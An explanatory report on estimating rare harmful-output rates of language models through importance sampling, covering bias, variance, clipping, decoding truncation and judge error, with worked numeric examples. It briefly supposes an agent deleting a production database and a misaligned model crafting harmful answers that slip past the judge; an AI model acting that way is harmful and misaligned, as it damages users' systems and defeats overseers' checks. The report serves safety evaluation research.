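# How reliable are AI failure rates estimated from reweighted samples?

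## Why estimate failure rates from reweighted samples?

Importance sampling is a statistical technique for estimating a quantity under one probability distribution from samples of another. Physicists were using it by 1949 to study particle transmission, and it later spread to reliability engineering, insurance and finance. Since 2024, researchers have applied it to language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They use it to estimate how often a model produces a harmful or otherwise unwanted response when the rate is too low to measure by running the model and counting those responses.

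A prompt has a failure rate because a language model's output is random. The model writes a response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the text so far, and the software draws the next token from those probabilities. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The same prompt can therefore produce different responses, and its failure probability is the total probability of all the responses that would count as failures. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) expresses this probability as an average. Each response scores 1 if it shows the failure and 0 if it does not, and the failure probability is the average score, with each response weighted by its probability under the model.

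In this report, the target model is the one whose failure rate the evaluator wants to estimate, running as it would in use. The event is the failure being measured, and a hit is a sample that shows it. The judge is the classifier or model that determines whether a response is a hit.

Very small failure probabilities matter when a model handles many messages. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of 2.5 billion messages a day for ChatGPT. If each message carried a one-in-a-million chance of some failure, that failure would occur about 2,500 times a day. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) focuses more on agents, which are models that run code and manage files with little supervision. Even a single run in which an agent deletes a production database may be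 unacceptable.

### What repeated sampling finds

Many safety tests collect only one or a few responses per prompt. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured how much this can miss. They used 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark, such as a request to write an email that tricks people into revealing their banking details. They added no jailbreaks, which are special wordings meant to get round a model's safety training. Five safety-trained models first answered each request once by greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token. Each model then answered each request 10,000 times at temperature 1.0, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. A judge model scored every answer from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and a score of 0.75 or more counted as harmful.

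| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five, the count rose from one request to 56. The ranking of models also changed. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B at small sample sizes, but to more after about 1,000 samples per request.

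The right-hand column shows the share of requests with at least one hit in 10,000 tries, which is not a failure rate. A request with a failure probability of one in 10,000 has a 63% chance of being counted. So does a request that the model always handles safely, if the judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, and Angell and colleagues acknowledge that judges of this kind are fallible. Olmo's score of 17.9% offers some reassurance. If the judge made such mistakes at the same rate on every model's answers, that rate could be no higher than about two in 100,000, or Olmo would have scored higher. But judges may well err more on one model's style of refusal than on another's, so some of the 74% for Llama-3.1-8B could still be judge error.

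*Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) describes the same effect on a single prompt, where the greedy answer was safe but several of the sampled answers were harmful. For some prompts, it reports a harmful share between 1% and 10%. A few thousand samples are enough to measure rates that high, but rates several orders of magnitude lower are difficult to measure this way.

### The cost of naive sampling

Naive sampling means drawing responses from the target model and counting hits, with no weights. Let p be the failure probability and n the number of samples. Each sample contributes 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, so one sample has variance p(1 − p), and the average of n independent samples has variance p(1 − p)/n. Taking the square root and dividing by p gives the relative standard error, which is the standard deviation of the estimate across runs as a fraction of the true value:

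relative standard error = √((1 − p) / (np))

For small p, this is close to 1/√(np), where np is the expected number of hits. Precision therefore depends on how many hits the run collects. An error of 10% takes about 100 hits, or about 100/p samples, a rule Owen (2018) gives in his *Monte Carlo* lecture slides. At p = 10⁻⁶, that is 10⁸ samples for one prompt. Covering all 313 StrongREJECT requests at that precision would take about 31 billion responses.

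Kleijnen, Ridder and Rubinstein (2010), in *Variance Reduction Techniques in Monte Carlo Methods*, want the estimate to fall within 10% of the truth with 95% confidence, which takes 385(1 − p)/p samples, nearly four times Owen's number. Liu and colleagues suggest only about 10⁶ samples for a probability of 10⁻⁵, which would yield around ten hits and a relative standard error of 32%. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) considers probabilities from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁹. The choice of standard makes little practical difference at the bottom of that range, because even Owen's rule needs 10¹¹ samples at 10⁻⁹.

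A naive run with no hits still gives an upper limit on the failure rate. If the rate is p, the chance of seeing no hits in n samples is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives approximately 3/n, so an evaluator who sees no hits can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule for n above 30 to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular adverse event in their own patients. Olmo-3-7B gave no harmful answer in 10,000 tries on 82% of the StrongREJECT requests, so the bound for each of those requests is 3 × 10⁻⁴. At 2.5 billion messages a day, a rate just under that bound would mean almost 750,000 failures daily.

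Lowering the bound to 10⁻⁶ takes three million samples without a failure. If the true rate is 10⁻⁶, a run that long has only a 5% chance of containing no failures. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, which gives medical guidance, adds that the thoroughness of the detection method matters as well as the sample size. If a judge misses half the failures, runs will appear free of failures more often than they should, and the 3/n formula doesn't account for this.

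Naive sampling is hardly able to distinguish between failure rates below the bound. Wu and Hilton (2024) point out in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* that when p is far below 1/n, the estimate is almost always 0, whether the true rate is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰.

### Sampling from somewhere else

Importance sampling collects its hits from a different distribution. The evaluator draws responses from a proposal, often a less safe version of the target model, in which the event is common, and then corrects for having done so. Write P(y) for the probability of response y under the target model, Q(y) for its probability under the proposal, and h(y) for the judge's verdict, 1 for a hit and 0 otherwise. Then

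p = Σ P(y) h(y) = Σ Q(y) × [P(y)/Q(y)] × h(y)

where both sums run over all possible responses. The second sum is the first with each term multiplied and divided by Q(y). It is also an average over responses from the proposal, which is the distribution the evaluator can afford to sample. The ratio P(y)/Q(y) is the importance weight of the response. In practice the evaluator draws n responses from the proposal, adds up the weights of the hits and divides by n.

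The identity holds only if Q(y) is above zero for every failing response the target model can produce. Angell and colleagues require this for every response the model can produce, harmful or not. The evaluator also needs the token probabilities of both models, which a chat window doesn't provide, because P(y) and Q(y) are products of those probabilities.

A small example shows why reweighting needs fewer samples. Suppose the target model answers a certain prompt in only three ways. It refuses with probability 0.9999, gives harmful answer A with probability 0.00006, and gives harmful answer B with probability 0.00004, so the failure rate p is 10⁻⁴. The proposal refuses with probability 0.8, gives A with probability 0.12, and gives B with probability 0.08. The weight of A is 0.00006/0.12 = 5 × 10⁻⁴, and the weight of B is 0.00004/0.08 = 5 × 10⁻⁴. On average, 500 samples from the proposal contain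 100 harmful answers, and with that many the estimate is 100 × 5 × 10⁻⁴ / 500 = 10⁻⁴, which equals p.

Since every hit has the same weight, the only source of error is random variation in the number of hits, and the earlier formula applies with the proposal's hit rate of 0.2 in place of p. The relative standard error is √(0.8/(500 × 0.2)), or about 9%. Naive sampling would need about 1.25 million samples to match this, 2,500 times as many. The example is similar in scale to a published claim. Angell and colleagues steer the target model's internal activations to make harmful answers more likely, and report that 500 samples suffice for probabilities around 10⁻⁴.

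The weights in the example are equal only for convenience. If the proposal keeps its 20% hit rate but gives A with probability 0.19 and B with probability 0.01, the weight of A falls to about 3 × 10⁻⁴ and the weight of B rises to 4 × 10⁻³. The identity still holds, and the run still contains about 100 hits. But around 95 of them are now A, so only about five hits represent B, which accounts for 40% of the true failure probability. The relative standard error doubles to 18%.

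Yang and colleagues separate the two sources of error in one formula. With r for the proposal's hit rate,

(relative standard error)² = (1/n) × [(1 − r)/r + D/r]

The first term measures how scarce hits are. In the second term, D is the chi-squared divergence, which measures how far the mix of failures in the proposal departs from the mix in the target model. D is 0 in the first version of the example and about 2.6 in the second version. D stays small when the proposal has what Yang and colleagues call coverage, which means that it produces every kind of failure that the target model does, in roughly the same proportions.

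The best possible proposal would produce only failures, in exactly those proportions. Every weight would then equal p, so a single sample would be enough to find p. Owen calls this proposal perfect but unattainable, because constructing it requires knowing p, which the evaluator is trying to estimate.

A good hand-built proposal can still bring large gains. Owen's slides simulate a software project of ten tasks with random durations and estimate the probability that it takes more than 70 days. This happened twice in 10,000 naive runs, an estimated probability of 2 × 10⁻⁴. Lengthening only the four tasks on the critical path and reweighting 200,000 runs gave 3.2 × 10⁻⁵, with a standard error of about 1%, so the naive estimate was about six times too high. Owen estimates that the method reduced the variance about 1,200-fold.

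He could build that proposal from a diagram of ten tasks. There is no such diagram for a language model, and the weight of a response is the product of probability ratios for hundreds of tokens. If the proposal's probabilities are 5% too high at each of 100 tokens, the weight is off by a factor of about 130.

### Bias, variance and consistency

Bias is the difference between an estimator's average over many runs and the true value. Variance measures how widely its estimates scatter around that average. An estimator is consistent if its estimates converge to the true value as the number of samples grows without limit. An estimator can do well on one of these properties and badly on another.

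Naive sampling with 1,000 samples at p = 10⁻⁶ is unbiased, since its estimates average 10⁻⁶ over endless runs, but no single run gives an estimate close to that. 99.9% of runs return zero, and nearly all the others return one in 1,000, which is a thousand times too high. A rule that always returns zero is useless and biased, but it has no variance. Its mean squared error, a common measure of accuracy equal to the squared bias plus the variance, is 1,000 times smaller than that of naive sampling.

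Similarly, an estimator can be consistent or unbiased without being both. Adding one imaginary hit to the count before dividing by n biases the estimate by 1/n, but this bias shrinks to zero as n grows, so the estimator is consistent. Using only the last sample gives an unbiased estimate that does not converge, however many samples the evaluator draws.

When the proposal meets the condition on Q(y), the importance-sampling estimate is unbiased at any sample size, so its average over infinitely many runs equals the true failure rate. It is also consistent, which means that the estimate from a single run converges to the true rate as the number of samples grows. Angell and colleagues state both properties for their estimator. But an evaluator usually has one run of a few hundred or a few thousand samples, and how far its estimate is likely to be from the true rate depends on the variance.

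### Three different failure rates

Two estimates can both be correct and still disagree, because "failure rate" can refer to different sources of randomness.

Everything above concerns the failure rate across *outputs for a fixed prompt*. Only the response varies, and the weight compares its probability under two models. A prompt whose greedy answer is a refusal can still have a failure probability of one in a thousand.

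*Inputs to a deterministic model.* Wu and Hilton draw the input at random and run the model at temperature 0, so each input either always triggers the event or never does. Their models are small transformers of one, two and four layers, and the event is that one particular token is the most probable next token. Each input's weight is its probability under the distribution of interest divided by its probability under the proposal. Because the models are so small, Wu and Hilton could run each on 2³² random inputs, about 4.3 billion, and compare their estimates with true rates between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. They care about rare inputs mainly because an input that is rare in testing can become common in use, especially if attackers look for it.

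The failure rate over both inputs and outputs is the rate an operator experiences, since users send varying prompts and the model samples its responses. It equals the average of the fixed-prompt failure probabilities, weighted by how often users send each prompt. If users send 1,000 prompts equally often, and one fails 1% of the time while the rest never fail, the overall rate is 10⁻⁵. Once someone has found the bad prompt, naive sampling can easily measure its failure rate. A precise estimate for any of the other 999 would be correct but wouldn't help estimate the overall rate. An evaluator who reweights both the prompts and the responses has to multiply the two weights.

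The greedy column in the StrongREJECT table gives the fraction of 313 deliberately harmful requests on which the model fails under deterministic decoding. Turning that fraction into an expected number of harmful answers per day would also require knowing how likely each request is to cause a failure under sampling and how often real users send requests like it.

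## What makes a reweighted estimate biased?

An importance-sampling estimate is unbiased if the proposal can produce every hit that the target model can produce and every weight equals P(y)/Q(y). Here P(y) is the target model's probability of producing the response y, and Q(y) is the probability with which the software actually drew it.

Owen's slides show that when the first condition fails, the estimate falls short, on average, by the total target-model probability of the hits that the proposal cannot produce. This happens because Q(y) cancels from every term where it is above zero, while terms where it is zero never enter the sum. Drawing more samples does not shrink this error.

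A language model normally meets the first condition because the function that produces its token probabilities gives every token a value above zero. As a safeguard, Angell and colleagues can also blend the steered model's probabilities with the target model's at each step, so that the proposal can produce any token the target model can. The evaluator's formula, the sampling software's settings, or the judge can still introduce bias.

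### Dividing by the sum of the weights

A self-normalised estimate divides the total weight of the hits by the total weight of all samples, instead of by n. Statisticians use it mainly when they know the target probabilities only up to an unknown constant. Suppose an operator filters a model's responses and redraws until one passes. Each passing response then has probability P(y)/Z, where Z is the unknown share of responses that pass. Z appears in both totals, so it cancels.

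The cost is bias. Write w for a sample's weight and h for the judge's verdict, and let A be the average of w × h over the n samples and B the average of w. A averages p over many runs and B averages 1. The estimate is A/B, and its error is

A/B − p = (A − pB)/B

The numerator averages zero. When B is close to 1, 1/B is close to 2 − B, so the average error is approximately minus the average of (A − pB) × B. In that product, terms that pair two different samples average zero, because the samples are independent and w(h − p) averages zero. Only the terms that pair a sample with itself remain:

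bias ≈ −(1/n) E_Q[w²(h − p)]

Here E_Q is the average over responses from the proposal. *Simulating general noise nearly as cheaply as Pauli noise* (2025), a physics paper, derives the same expression from a Taylor expansion.

As a fraction of p, the bias is roughly (1 − p)(w_safe − w_hit)/n, where w_hit is the average weight of the target model's hits and w_safe is the average weight of its other responses. A proposal built to produce failures gives small weights to hits and weights above 1 to refusals, so the bias is upward. In the earlier three-answer example, with p = 10⁻⁴ and a proposal that fails 20% of the time, a refusal has weight 1.25 and a hit has weight 5 × 10⁻⁴. With 500 samples, the estimate is on average about 0.25% higher than p, which is negligible.

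The bias stops being negligible when the proposal fails too often. If the proposal refuses 1% of the time, each refusal has a weight of about 100 and the formula gives a bias of 20%. The real bias is far larger, because the formula holds only when B is close to 1. About one run in 150 contains no refusals. Every sample in such a run is a hit, so the two totals are equal and the estimate is exactly 1, whatever the true rate. These runs alone raise the average estimate to about 0.0066, or 66 times the true rate. The plain estimate from the same samples has a relative standard error below 0.5%.

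Llorente and Martino (2026), in *Optimality in importance sampling*, explain that a self-normalised estimate always lies between the lowest and highest verdicts in the sample, because it is a weighted average of them. They count this as an advantage, and for common events it often is. But when failures are rare, the sample needs to include safe responses as well as failures. The perfect proposal for the plain estimate produces only failures, so a self-normalised estimate based on it would always be 1. Owen (2025), in *Zero variance self-normalized importance sampling via estimating equations*, therefore requires a proposal that can produce everything the target model can, including harmless responses.

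Self-normalising also limits precision. Even with its best proposal, which produces hits half the time, the self-normalised estimate has a relative standard error of about 2/√n, or 9% at 500 samples. The plain estimate has no such minimum. In the three-answer example, self-normalising raises the error from the plain estimate's 9% to 11%.

Dividing A by B lowers the error when the two tend to rise and fall together, because the division cancels their shared fluctuation. In large samples, it lowers the variance only when w_hit − 1 exceeds half of w_all − 1, where w_hit is the average weight of the target model's hits and w_all is the average weight of all its responses. Since w_all is never below 1, w_hit must be above 1. A proposal that makes failures more common is meant to give hits an average weight below 1.

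Common events can meet the condition easily. Suppose the evaluator in the three-answer example wants to estimate the refusal rate, which is 0.9999. The plain estimate from 500 samples has a standard error of 0.022, and a run with 410 refusals gives an estimate of 1.025, which is impossible for a rate. The self-normalised estimate has a standard error of about 10⁻⁵, roughly 2,000 times smaller.

General bounds on the bias are of little use when the failure rate is low. *BR-SNIS* (Cardoso, Samsonov and colleagues, 2022) cites a bound of 12κ/n, where κ is the average squared weight under the proposal. In the three-answer example, this bound is 0.03, or 300 times p, while the actual bias is about 2.5 × 10⁻⁷. The paper's method reduces the bias by dividing the samples into successive pools. It carries one response from each pool into the next, chosen with probability proportional to its weight,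 and leaves the early pools out of the final average. If the weights have an upper limit, the bias falls exponentially with the number of pools left out.

Owen's alternative uses two proposals, one aimed at failures and one at safe responses. He starts from an equation that the true rate solves: the average of h − p under the target model is zero. Hits contribute 1 − p to that average and safe responses contribute −p, and he estimates the two contributions from separate samples. For a failure rate, the solution is

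estimate = A₊/(A₊ + A₋)

where A₊ is the average of w × h over samples from the first proposal, and A₋ is the average of w × (1 − h) over samples from the second. An unknown constant in the target probabilities still cancels, but a first sample made up entirely of hits no longer forces the answer to 1. The variance can approach zero as the two proposals improve. The evaluator must know both proposals' probabilities exactly, or at least the ratio of their unknown constants, and Owen leaves open how to build good proposals.

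An evaluator who can compute P(y) exactly gains little from Owen's formula. In that case, A₋ estimates the probability of a safe response, which is almost 1, so the formula gives nearly the same answer as the plain estimate.

### Clipping large weights

When a few samples carry most of the weight, an evaluator can limit their influence by clipping, which replaces every weight above a threshold with the threshold itself. *Distilling Importance Sampling for Likelihood Free Inference* (2019) describes this method, which Ionides introduced in 2008. Clipping usually reduces the variance of the estimate and increases its bias. In a plain estimate of a failure rate, the bias can only be downward, because clipping never increases a sample's contribution.

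In the lopsided version of the three-answer example, harmful answer A has a weight of about 3 × 10⁻⁴ and the rarely sampled answer B has a weight of 4 × 10⁻³. Capping weights at 10⁻³ doesn't change A's weight, but it cuts B's average contribution from 4 × 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁵. The estimate then averages 7 × 10⁻⁵, which is 30% too low. All of the loss comes from B, the failure that the proposal already underrepresents.

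Clipping can instead bias a self-normalised estimate upward. The same threshold would reduce each refusal's weight from 1.25 to 10⁻³. Because these weights make up almost the whole denominator, the estimate would settle near 8%, about 800 times the true rate.

Some researchers discard the samples with the largest weights instead. *Coarse-Grained Boltzmann Generators* (2026) reweights simulated molecules, and dropping the top 1% substantially improves its results. Dropping 10–20% gives the highest effective sample size, a measure of how evenly the weight is spread, but biases the reweighted distributions. An evaluator who chose the cut-off that maximised effective sample size would therefore discard too many samples.

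*Doubly Robust Estimation with Stabilized Weights for Binary Proximal Outcomes* (2025), a paper on clinical-trial methods, bounds the bias from limiting the weights by a constant times the average weight outside the limits. If the limits widen as the sample grows, the bias goes to zero. When a failure is rare, though, the weight above the limit may make up most of the quantity the evaluator wants to measure.

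*Error Bounds for Importance Sampling with Estimated Proposal Distributions* (2026) sets a minimum value for the denominator of the self-normalised estimate and leaves the weights unchanged. This changes the estimate only in runs where the average weight is unusually small. In the example with 1% refusals, a run in which every sample is a hit gives an estimate of 1. A minimum of 0.5 would lower that estimate to 2 × 10⁻⁴, which is twice the true rate.

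### Top-p and top-k sampling

Text-generation software often removes unlikely tokens before each draw. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose total probability passes a threshold, such as 0.95 (*Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees*, 2026). *Qrita* (2026) calls these two methods the standard way of controlling randomness in language models, so an evaluator may be using them by default.

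Truncating the proposal's token probabilities violates the first condition. Removing one token removes every response that continues from it, so the estimate omits the target model's probability of any failures among those responses. A steered model makes one kind of harmful answer likely, so truncation tends to keep those answers and remove failures that the target model can produce but the steered model rarely does. Angell and colleagues' blending does not prevent this if the software truncates the blended probabilities afterwards.

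A second error can offset the first. After removing tokens, the software scales up the remaining probabilities so that they sum to 1. If it then reports the original probabilities, the evaluator's Q(y) is too small and the weights are too large. With top-p at 0.95, the error is a factor of up to 1/0.95 per token, so the weight of a 100-token response can be about 170 times too large. The total bias may then be upward or downward. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) concludes that the sampler has to report the distribution from which it drew the token. That corrects the weights, but the downward bias from the missing responses remains.

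The simplest solution is to turn truncation off in the proposal. If the operator serves the target model with top-p sampling, the evaluator should apply the same truncation and rescaling when computing P(y). Responses that the operator's truncation excludes then have probability zero, so the proposal does not need to generate them.

### Different software for sampling and scoring

Even without truncation, two programs running the same model can compute different probabilities for the same token. Researchers have studied this mostly in reinforcement learning, where a fast inference engine such as vLLM generates responses and a separate training engine such as FSDP computes the updates. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the mismatch to differences in low-level routines, the order in which numbers are added, and numerical precision. An evaluator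 who samples with one program and scores with another has the same problem.

*Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) compared training and inference engines on identical copies of Qwen3-8B. Their log-probabilities for the tokens in a response to a competition mathematics problem differed clearly, and at some positions the most probable token was different.

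Like any per-token error, such gaps compound over a long response. Gaps with random signs partly cancel in the log of a response's weight, but they still bias the average weight upward. Suppose each failing response has 300 tokens and the gaps are independent, with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.05. The error in the log of the weight then has a standard deviation of 0.87. Exponentiating makes the overestimates larger than the underestimates, so the estimated failure rate is about 45% too high on average.

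The corrections used in training can't be applied directly to failure rate estimates. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) distinguishes sequence-level ratios, which multiply over the whole response, from token-level ratios, which treat each token separately. Estimating a failure rate requires the whole product, because a token-level ratio adjusts the probability of the next token but not the probability of the text before it. Truncating the ratios, another common correction in training, amounts to clipping them.

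Both kinds of ratio require the probabilities that the inference engine used when it drew the tokens, so the evaluator should save those during sampling. The target model's probabilities should come from the software that will serve it, since that system's failure rate is the one that matters. Rescoring the tokens under both models in a second program also works if the two programs' probabilities differ by the same factor for both models. But that factor may not be the same, because steering changes the model's internal activations.

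### Choosing the proposal from its own results

Tuning a proposal does not bias the estimate if the evaluator draws new samples afterwards. Angell and colleagues first drew responses under randomly chosen settings for steering strength, blending, and the point at which generation switches back to the target model. Using 10% of the StrongREJECT requests, they selected the settings that gave the weighted hits the highest probability. They then drew 1,000 new responses per request from the selected proposal. These responses give an unbiased estimate whichever proposal was selected, as long as the two conditions hold.

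Selecting among finished estimates can bias the reported result even when each estimate is unbiased. Suppose an evaluator tries three proposals, draws a sample of 50 from each, and reports the estimate with the smallest error bar. If all three behave like the lopsided proposal, which gives answer B only 1% of the time, each sample has a 61% chance of containing no B. A sample without B gives an estimate of around 6 × 10⁻⁵ with a deceptively small error bar. At least one of the three samples will lack B 94% of the time, so the evaluator will usually report a figure about 40% too low.

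Adaptive sampling, where each round's results shape the next proposal, can introduce a subtler bias. Owen warns against weighting the rounds by their estimated precision, because the estimated variance is typically correlated with the estimate. He suggests fixing the weights in advance, with round k weighted in proportion to √k. Some adaptive methods also recompute the weights of early samples using proposals learned later. Those weights then depend on later data, which makes an unbiased estimate hard to obtain.

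### Enlarging the event after sampling

An evaluator may change the definition of failure after a run, for instance by lowering the judge's cut-off from 0.75 to 0.5. Liu and colleagues show why reusing the old samples can then bias the estimate. The ideal proposal for the original definition produces only responses that met the old cut-off, so it never produces the responses that the lower cut-off adds. The reused estimate omits the total probability of those added responses and is too low by that amount.

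Liu and colleagues' proof concerns the ideal proposal. A real steered model can usually produce the new responses, and when it can, the reused estimate remains unbiased in principle. But tuning the proposal towards the old event may have made the new responses so unlikely that a typical run contains none. In Liu and colleagues' tests, the reused estimates fell further behind as the event grew. Narrowing the event is safer, because a proposal that can produce every response in the old event can also produce every response in the narrower one.

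### Judge error

All of this treats the judge's verdict as the truth. What the estimate measures is how often the judge would flag the target model's responses. If the judge misses a share m of real failures and wrongly flags a share f of safe responses, the estimate averages

p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f

When the true failure rate is 10⁻⁶, a false-alarm rate of 10⁻⁵ makes the flagged rate 11 times the failure rate. Confirming that the false-alarm rate is below 10⁻⁶ would take about three million hand-checked safe responses with no false alarms.

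Reweighting does not change this average, but it can make a single mistake distort the estimate much more. Suppose an evaluator draws 1,000 responses from a proposal that produces failures 20% of the time, and the true failure rate is 10⁻⁶. Each real failure has a weight of about 5 × 10⁻⁶, so the 200 or so failures together give an estimate of 10⁻⁶. If the judge also wrongly flags one ordinary response with weight 1, that response adds 1/1,000, or 10⁻³, making the estimate about a thousand times too high. Missing one typical real failure would lower the estimate by only 0.5%.

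With a false-alarm rate of 10⁻⁵, fewer than 1% of such runs would contain a false alarm. The other runs would give estimates close to the true failure rate and well below the rate at which the judge flags the target model's responses. A large naive run scored by the same judge would give an estimate close to that higher rate, so the reweighted and naive estimates could disagree even if the weights were correct.

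The evaluator can catch the worst false alarms with little effort by reading the flagged responses in order of weight, starting with the largest. Deleting heavily weighted responses without reading them would be a mistake, because a real failure that the proposal seldom produces can also have a weight close to 1. Reading only flagged responses won't find failures that the judge missed. Angell and colleagues note that a sufficiently capable misaligned model could produce harmful responses that evade detection, in which case the misses would not be random.

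### Bias against variance

An evaluator can choose between a biased and an unbiased estimator by comparing their mean squared errors, which add the squared bias to the variance. The table shows the root mean squared error, as a percentage of the true rate, for the plain estimate and the one clipped at 10⁻³ under the lopsided proposal.

| Samples | Plain estimate | Clipped estimate |
|---|---|---|
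| 50 | 58% | 37% |
| 500 | 18% | 31% |
| 5,000 | 6% | 30% |

Clipping is better than the plain estimate below about 160 samples. Above that, the plain estimate is better because its error keeps shrinking, while clipping's 30% bias remains. The self-normalised estimate's bias shrinks like 1/n, so its squared bias shrinks like 1/n², faster than its variance. With enough samples, whether it beats the plain estimate depends only on which has the lower variance. Estimators that extrapolate from more common events, or use a model's internal activations, also introduce some bias to reduce variance.

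The usual error bar reflects only the variance, because the evaluator computes it from the spread of the samples. At 500,000 samples, the clipped estimate would be about 7.0 × 10⁻⁵ with a standard error of 0.02 × 10⁻⁵, so the true rate of 10⁻⁴ would be more than 100 standard errors away. Truncated sampling, mismatched scores and a faulty judge can each cause the same kind of fixed error, which more samples from the same set-up will not reveal.

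## Why can an unbiased estimate be too low in almost every run?

An estimate with none of these faults can still be far too low in nearly every run. An estimate is unbiased if its average over many runs equals the true rate, and a few very large overestimates can bring the average up to that rate even when all the other runs are too low.

Suppose a target model can fail on a prompt in two ways. It gives harmful answer A with probability 10⁻⁶ and harmful answer B with probability 9 × 10⁻⁶, so the failure rate p is 10⁻⁵. The proposal gives A with probability 0.5. It gives B with probability 10⁻⁵, hardly more often than the target model does, and otherwise refuses. The weight of A is 10⁻⁶/0.5 = 2 × 10⁻⁶, and the weight of B is 9 × 10⁻⁶/10⁻⁵ = 0.9.

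The chance that 1,000 samples contain no B is (1 − 10⁻⁵)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 99%. A run without B has about 500 As, so its estimate is about 500 × 2 × 10⁻⁶ / 1,000 = 10⁻⁶, a tenth of the true rate. All its hits have the same weight, so its error bar reflects only the random variation in the number of As and is about 3% of the estimate. In the other 1% of runs, B usually appears once and adds 0.9/1,000 to the estimate, raising it to about 9 × 10⁻⁴, or 90 times the true rate. The average over all runs is about 0.99 × 10⁻⁶ + 0.01 × 9 × 10⁻⁴, or about 10⁻⁵, which matches the true rate.

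A moderately larger sample mostly makes the wrong answer look more precise:

| Samples | Runs with no B | Estimate and error bar without B | Estimate with one B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 99% | 10⁻⁶ ± 3% | 9 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 10,000 | 90% | 10⁻⁶ ± 1% | 9 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 100,000 | 37% | 10⁻⁶ ± 0.3% | 10⁻⁵ |

Repeating the run doesn't help much either. There is a 95% chance that five separate runs of 1,000 samples will all miss B, and in that case their estimates will agree closely. A naive run of 1,000 samples also has a 99% chance of finding nothing, but it then returns zero, and the evaluator can conclude only that the rate is probably below 0.003. The reweighted run is almost as unlikely to find B, but its estimate looks precise.

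The same pattern can mislead researchers who test an estimator against a known failure rate. Yang and colleagues point out that the squared relative error of an underestimate is at most 1, while that of an estimate 100 times the true rate is 9,801. In the two-path example, the true mean squared relative error at 1,000 samples is about 81, nearly all of it from the 1% of runs that contain B. A researcher who repeats the run 100 times has a 37% chance of never seeing B, and would then measure a mean squared relative error of 0.81. Yang and colleagues therefore judge estimators by how many orders of magnitude the estimate is from the true rate in 95% of runs.

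### Why the errors are lopsided

Overestimates have a limit, which follows from Markov's inequality. If more than one run in c gave an estimate above c times the true rate, those runs alone would push the average above the true rate. No other run could compensate, because an estimate made of non-negative weights is never below zero. So for any non-negative unbiased estimate,

probability(estimate > c × p) < 1/c

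At most 1.1% of runs can therefore give an estimate 90 times too high. In the two-path example 1.0% do, which is close to the maximum the inequality allows.

Underestimates have no such limit. An estimator can return a tenth or a thousandth of the true rate in 99.9% of runs and still be unbiased, if its estimates in the remaining runs are high enough. *Sandwiching the marginal likelihood using bidirectional Monte Carlo* (2015), which estimates a different quantity with similar methods, warns that unbiased estimators commonly behave this way when the estimates span many orders of magnitude.

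*Measuring the reliability of MCMC inference with bidirectional Monte Carlo* (2016) explains that the log of a non-negative unbiased estimate is on average at or below the log of the true value. In the two-path example, the average base-10 log of the estimate is −5.97, while the log of the true rate is −5, so on a log scale the estimate is on average almost an order of magnitude too low.

An evaluator can use Markov's inequality to turn a reweighted estimate into a lower limit on the failure rate. An estimate exceeds 20 times the true rate in fewer than 5% of runs, so the evaluator can be 95% confident that the true rate is at least a twentieth of the estimate. Independent runs give a tighter limit. The chance that five estimates all exceed twice the true rate is below 1/2⁵, or about 3%, so the evaluator can be about 97% confident that the true rate is at least half the lowest estimate. These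 limits also hold for a plain estimate with clipped weights, whose average is at or below the true rate, but not for the self-normalised estimate, whose average can be far above it.

No comparable calculation gives an upper bound. *Sandwiching the marginal likelihood* explains that a lower bound only requires finding regions with high probability, while an upper bound requires showing that no further probability lies elsewhere. A run that finds A shows that the model can fail at least that often, but it provides almost no evidence about B.

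### Scarce hits and uneven weights

The formula that Yang and colleagues use to separate the two sources of error explains both the 3% error bar and the much larger real error. Let r be the proposal's hit rate. The average weight of a hit is p/r. For a particular response, the weight is p/r multiplied by

s(y) = (the response's share of the target model's failures) / (its share of the proposal's hits)

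If the proposal had perfect coverage, s would be 1 for every hit. In the two-path example, path A accounts for a tenth of the target model's failures and nearly all the proposal's hits, so s is 0.1. Path B accounts for nine tenths of the failures but only one in 50,000 of the proposal's hits, so s is 45,000.

The chi-squared divergence D is the average of (s − 1)² over the proposal's hits. Since s averages 1, the average of s² is 1 + D, and the average squared contribution of a sample is r × (p/r)² × (1 + D). Subtracting p² gives the variance of one sample. Dividing by np² then gives

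(relative standard error)² = (1/n) × [(1 − r)/r + D/r]

In the two-path example, half the samples are hits, so the scarcity term (1 − r)/r is 1. The coverage term D/r is about 81,000. With 1,000 samples, the relative standard error is √(81,001/1,000), or 900%. But a run without B contains only As, so the evaluator would calculate D as zero, leaving only the scarcity term, and report a relative standard error of √(1/1,000), or 3%.

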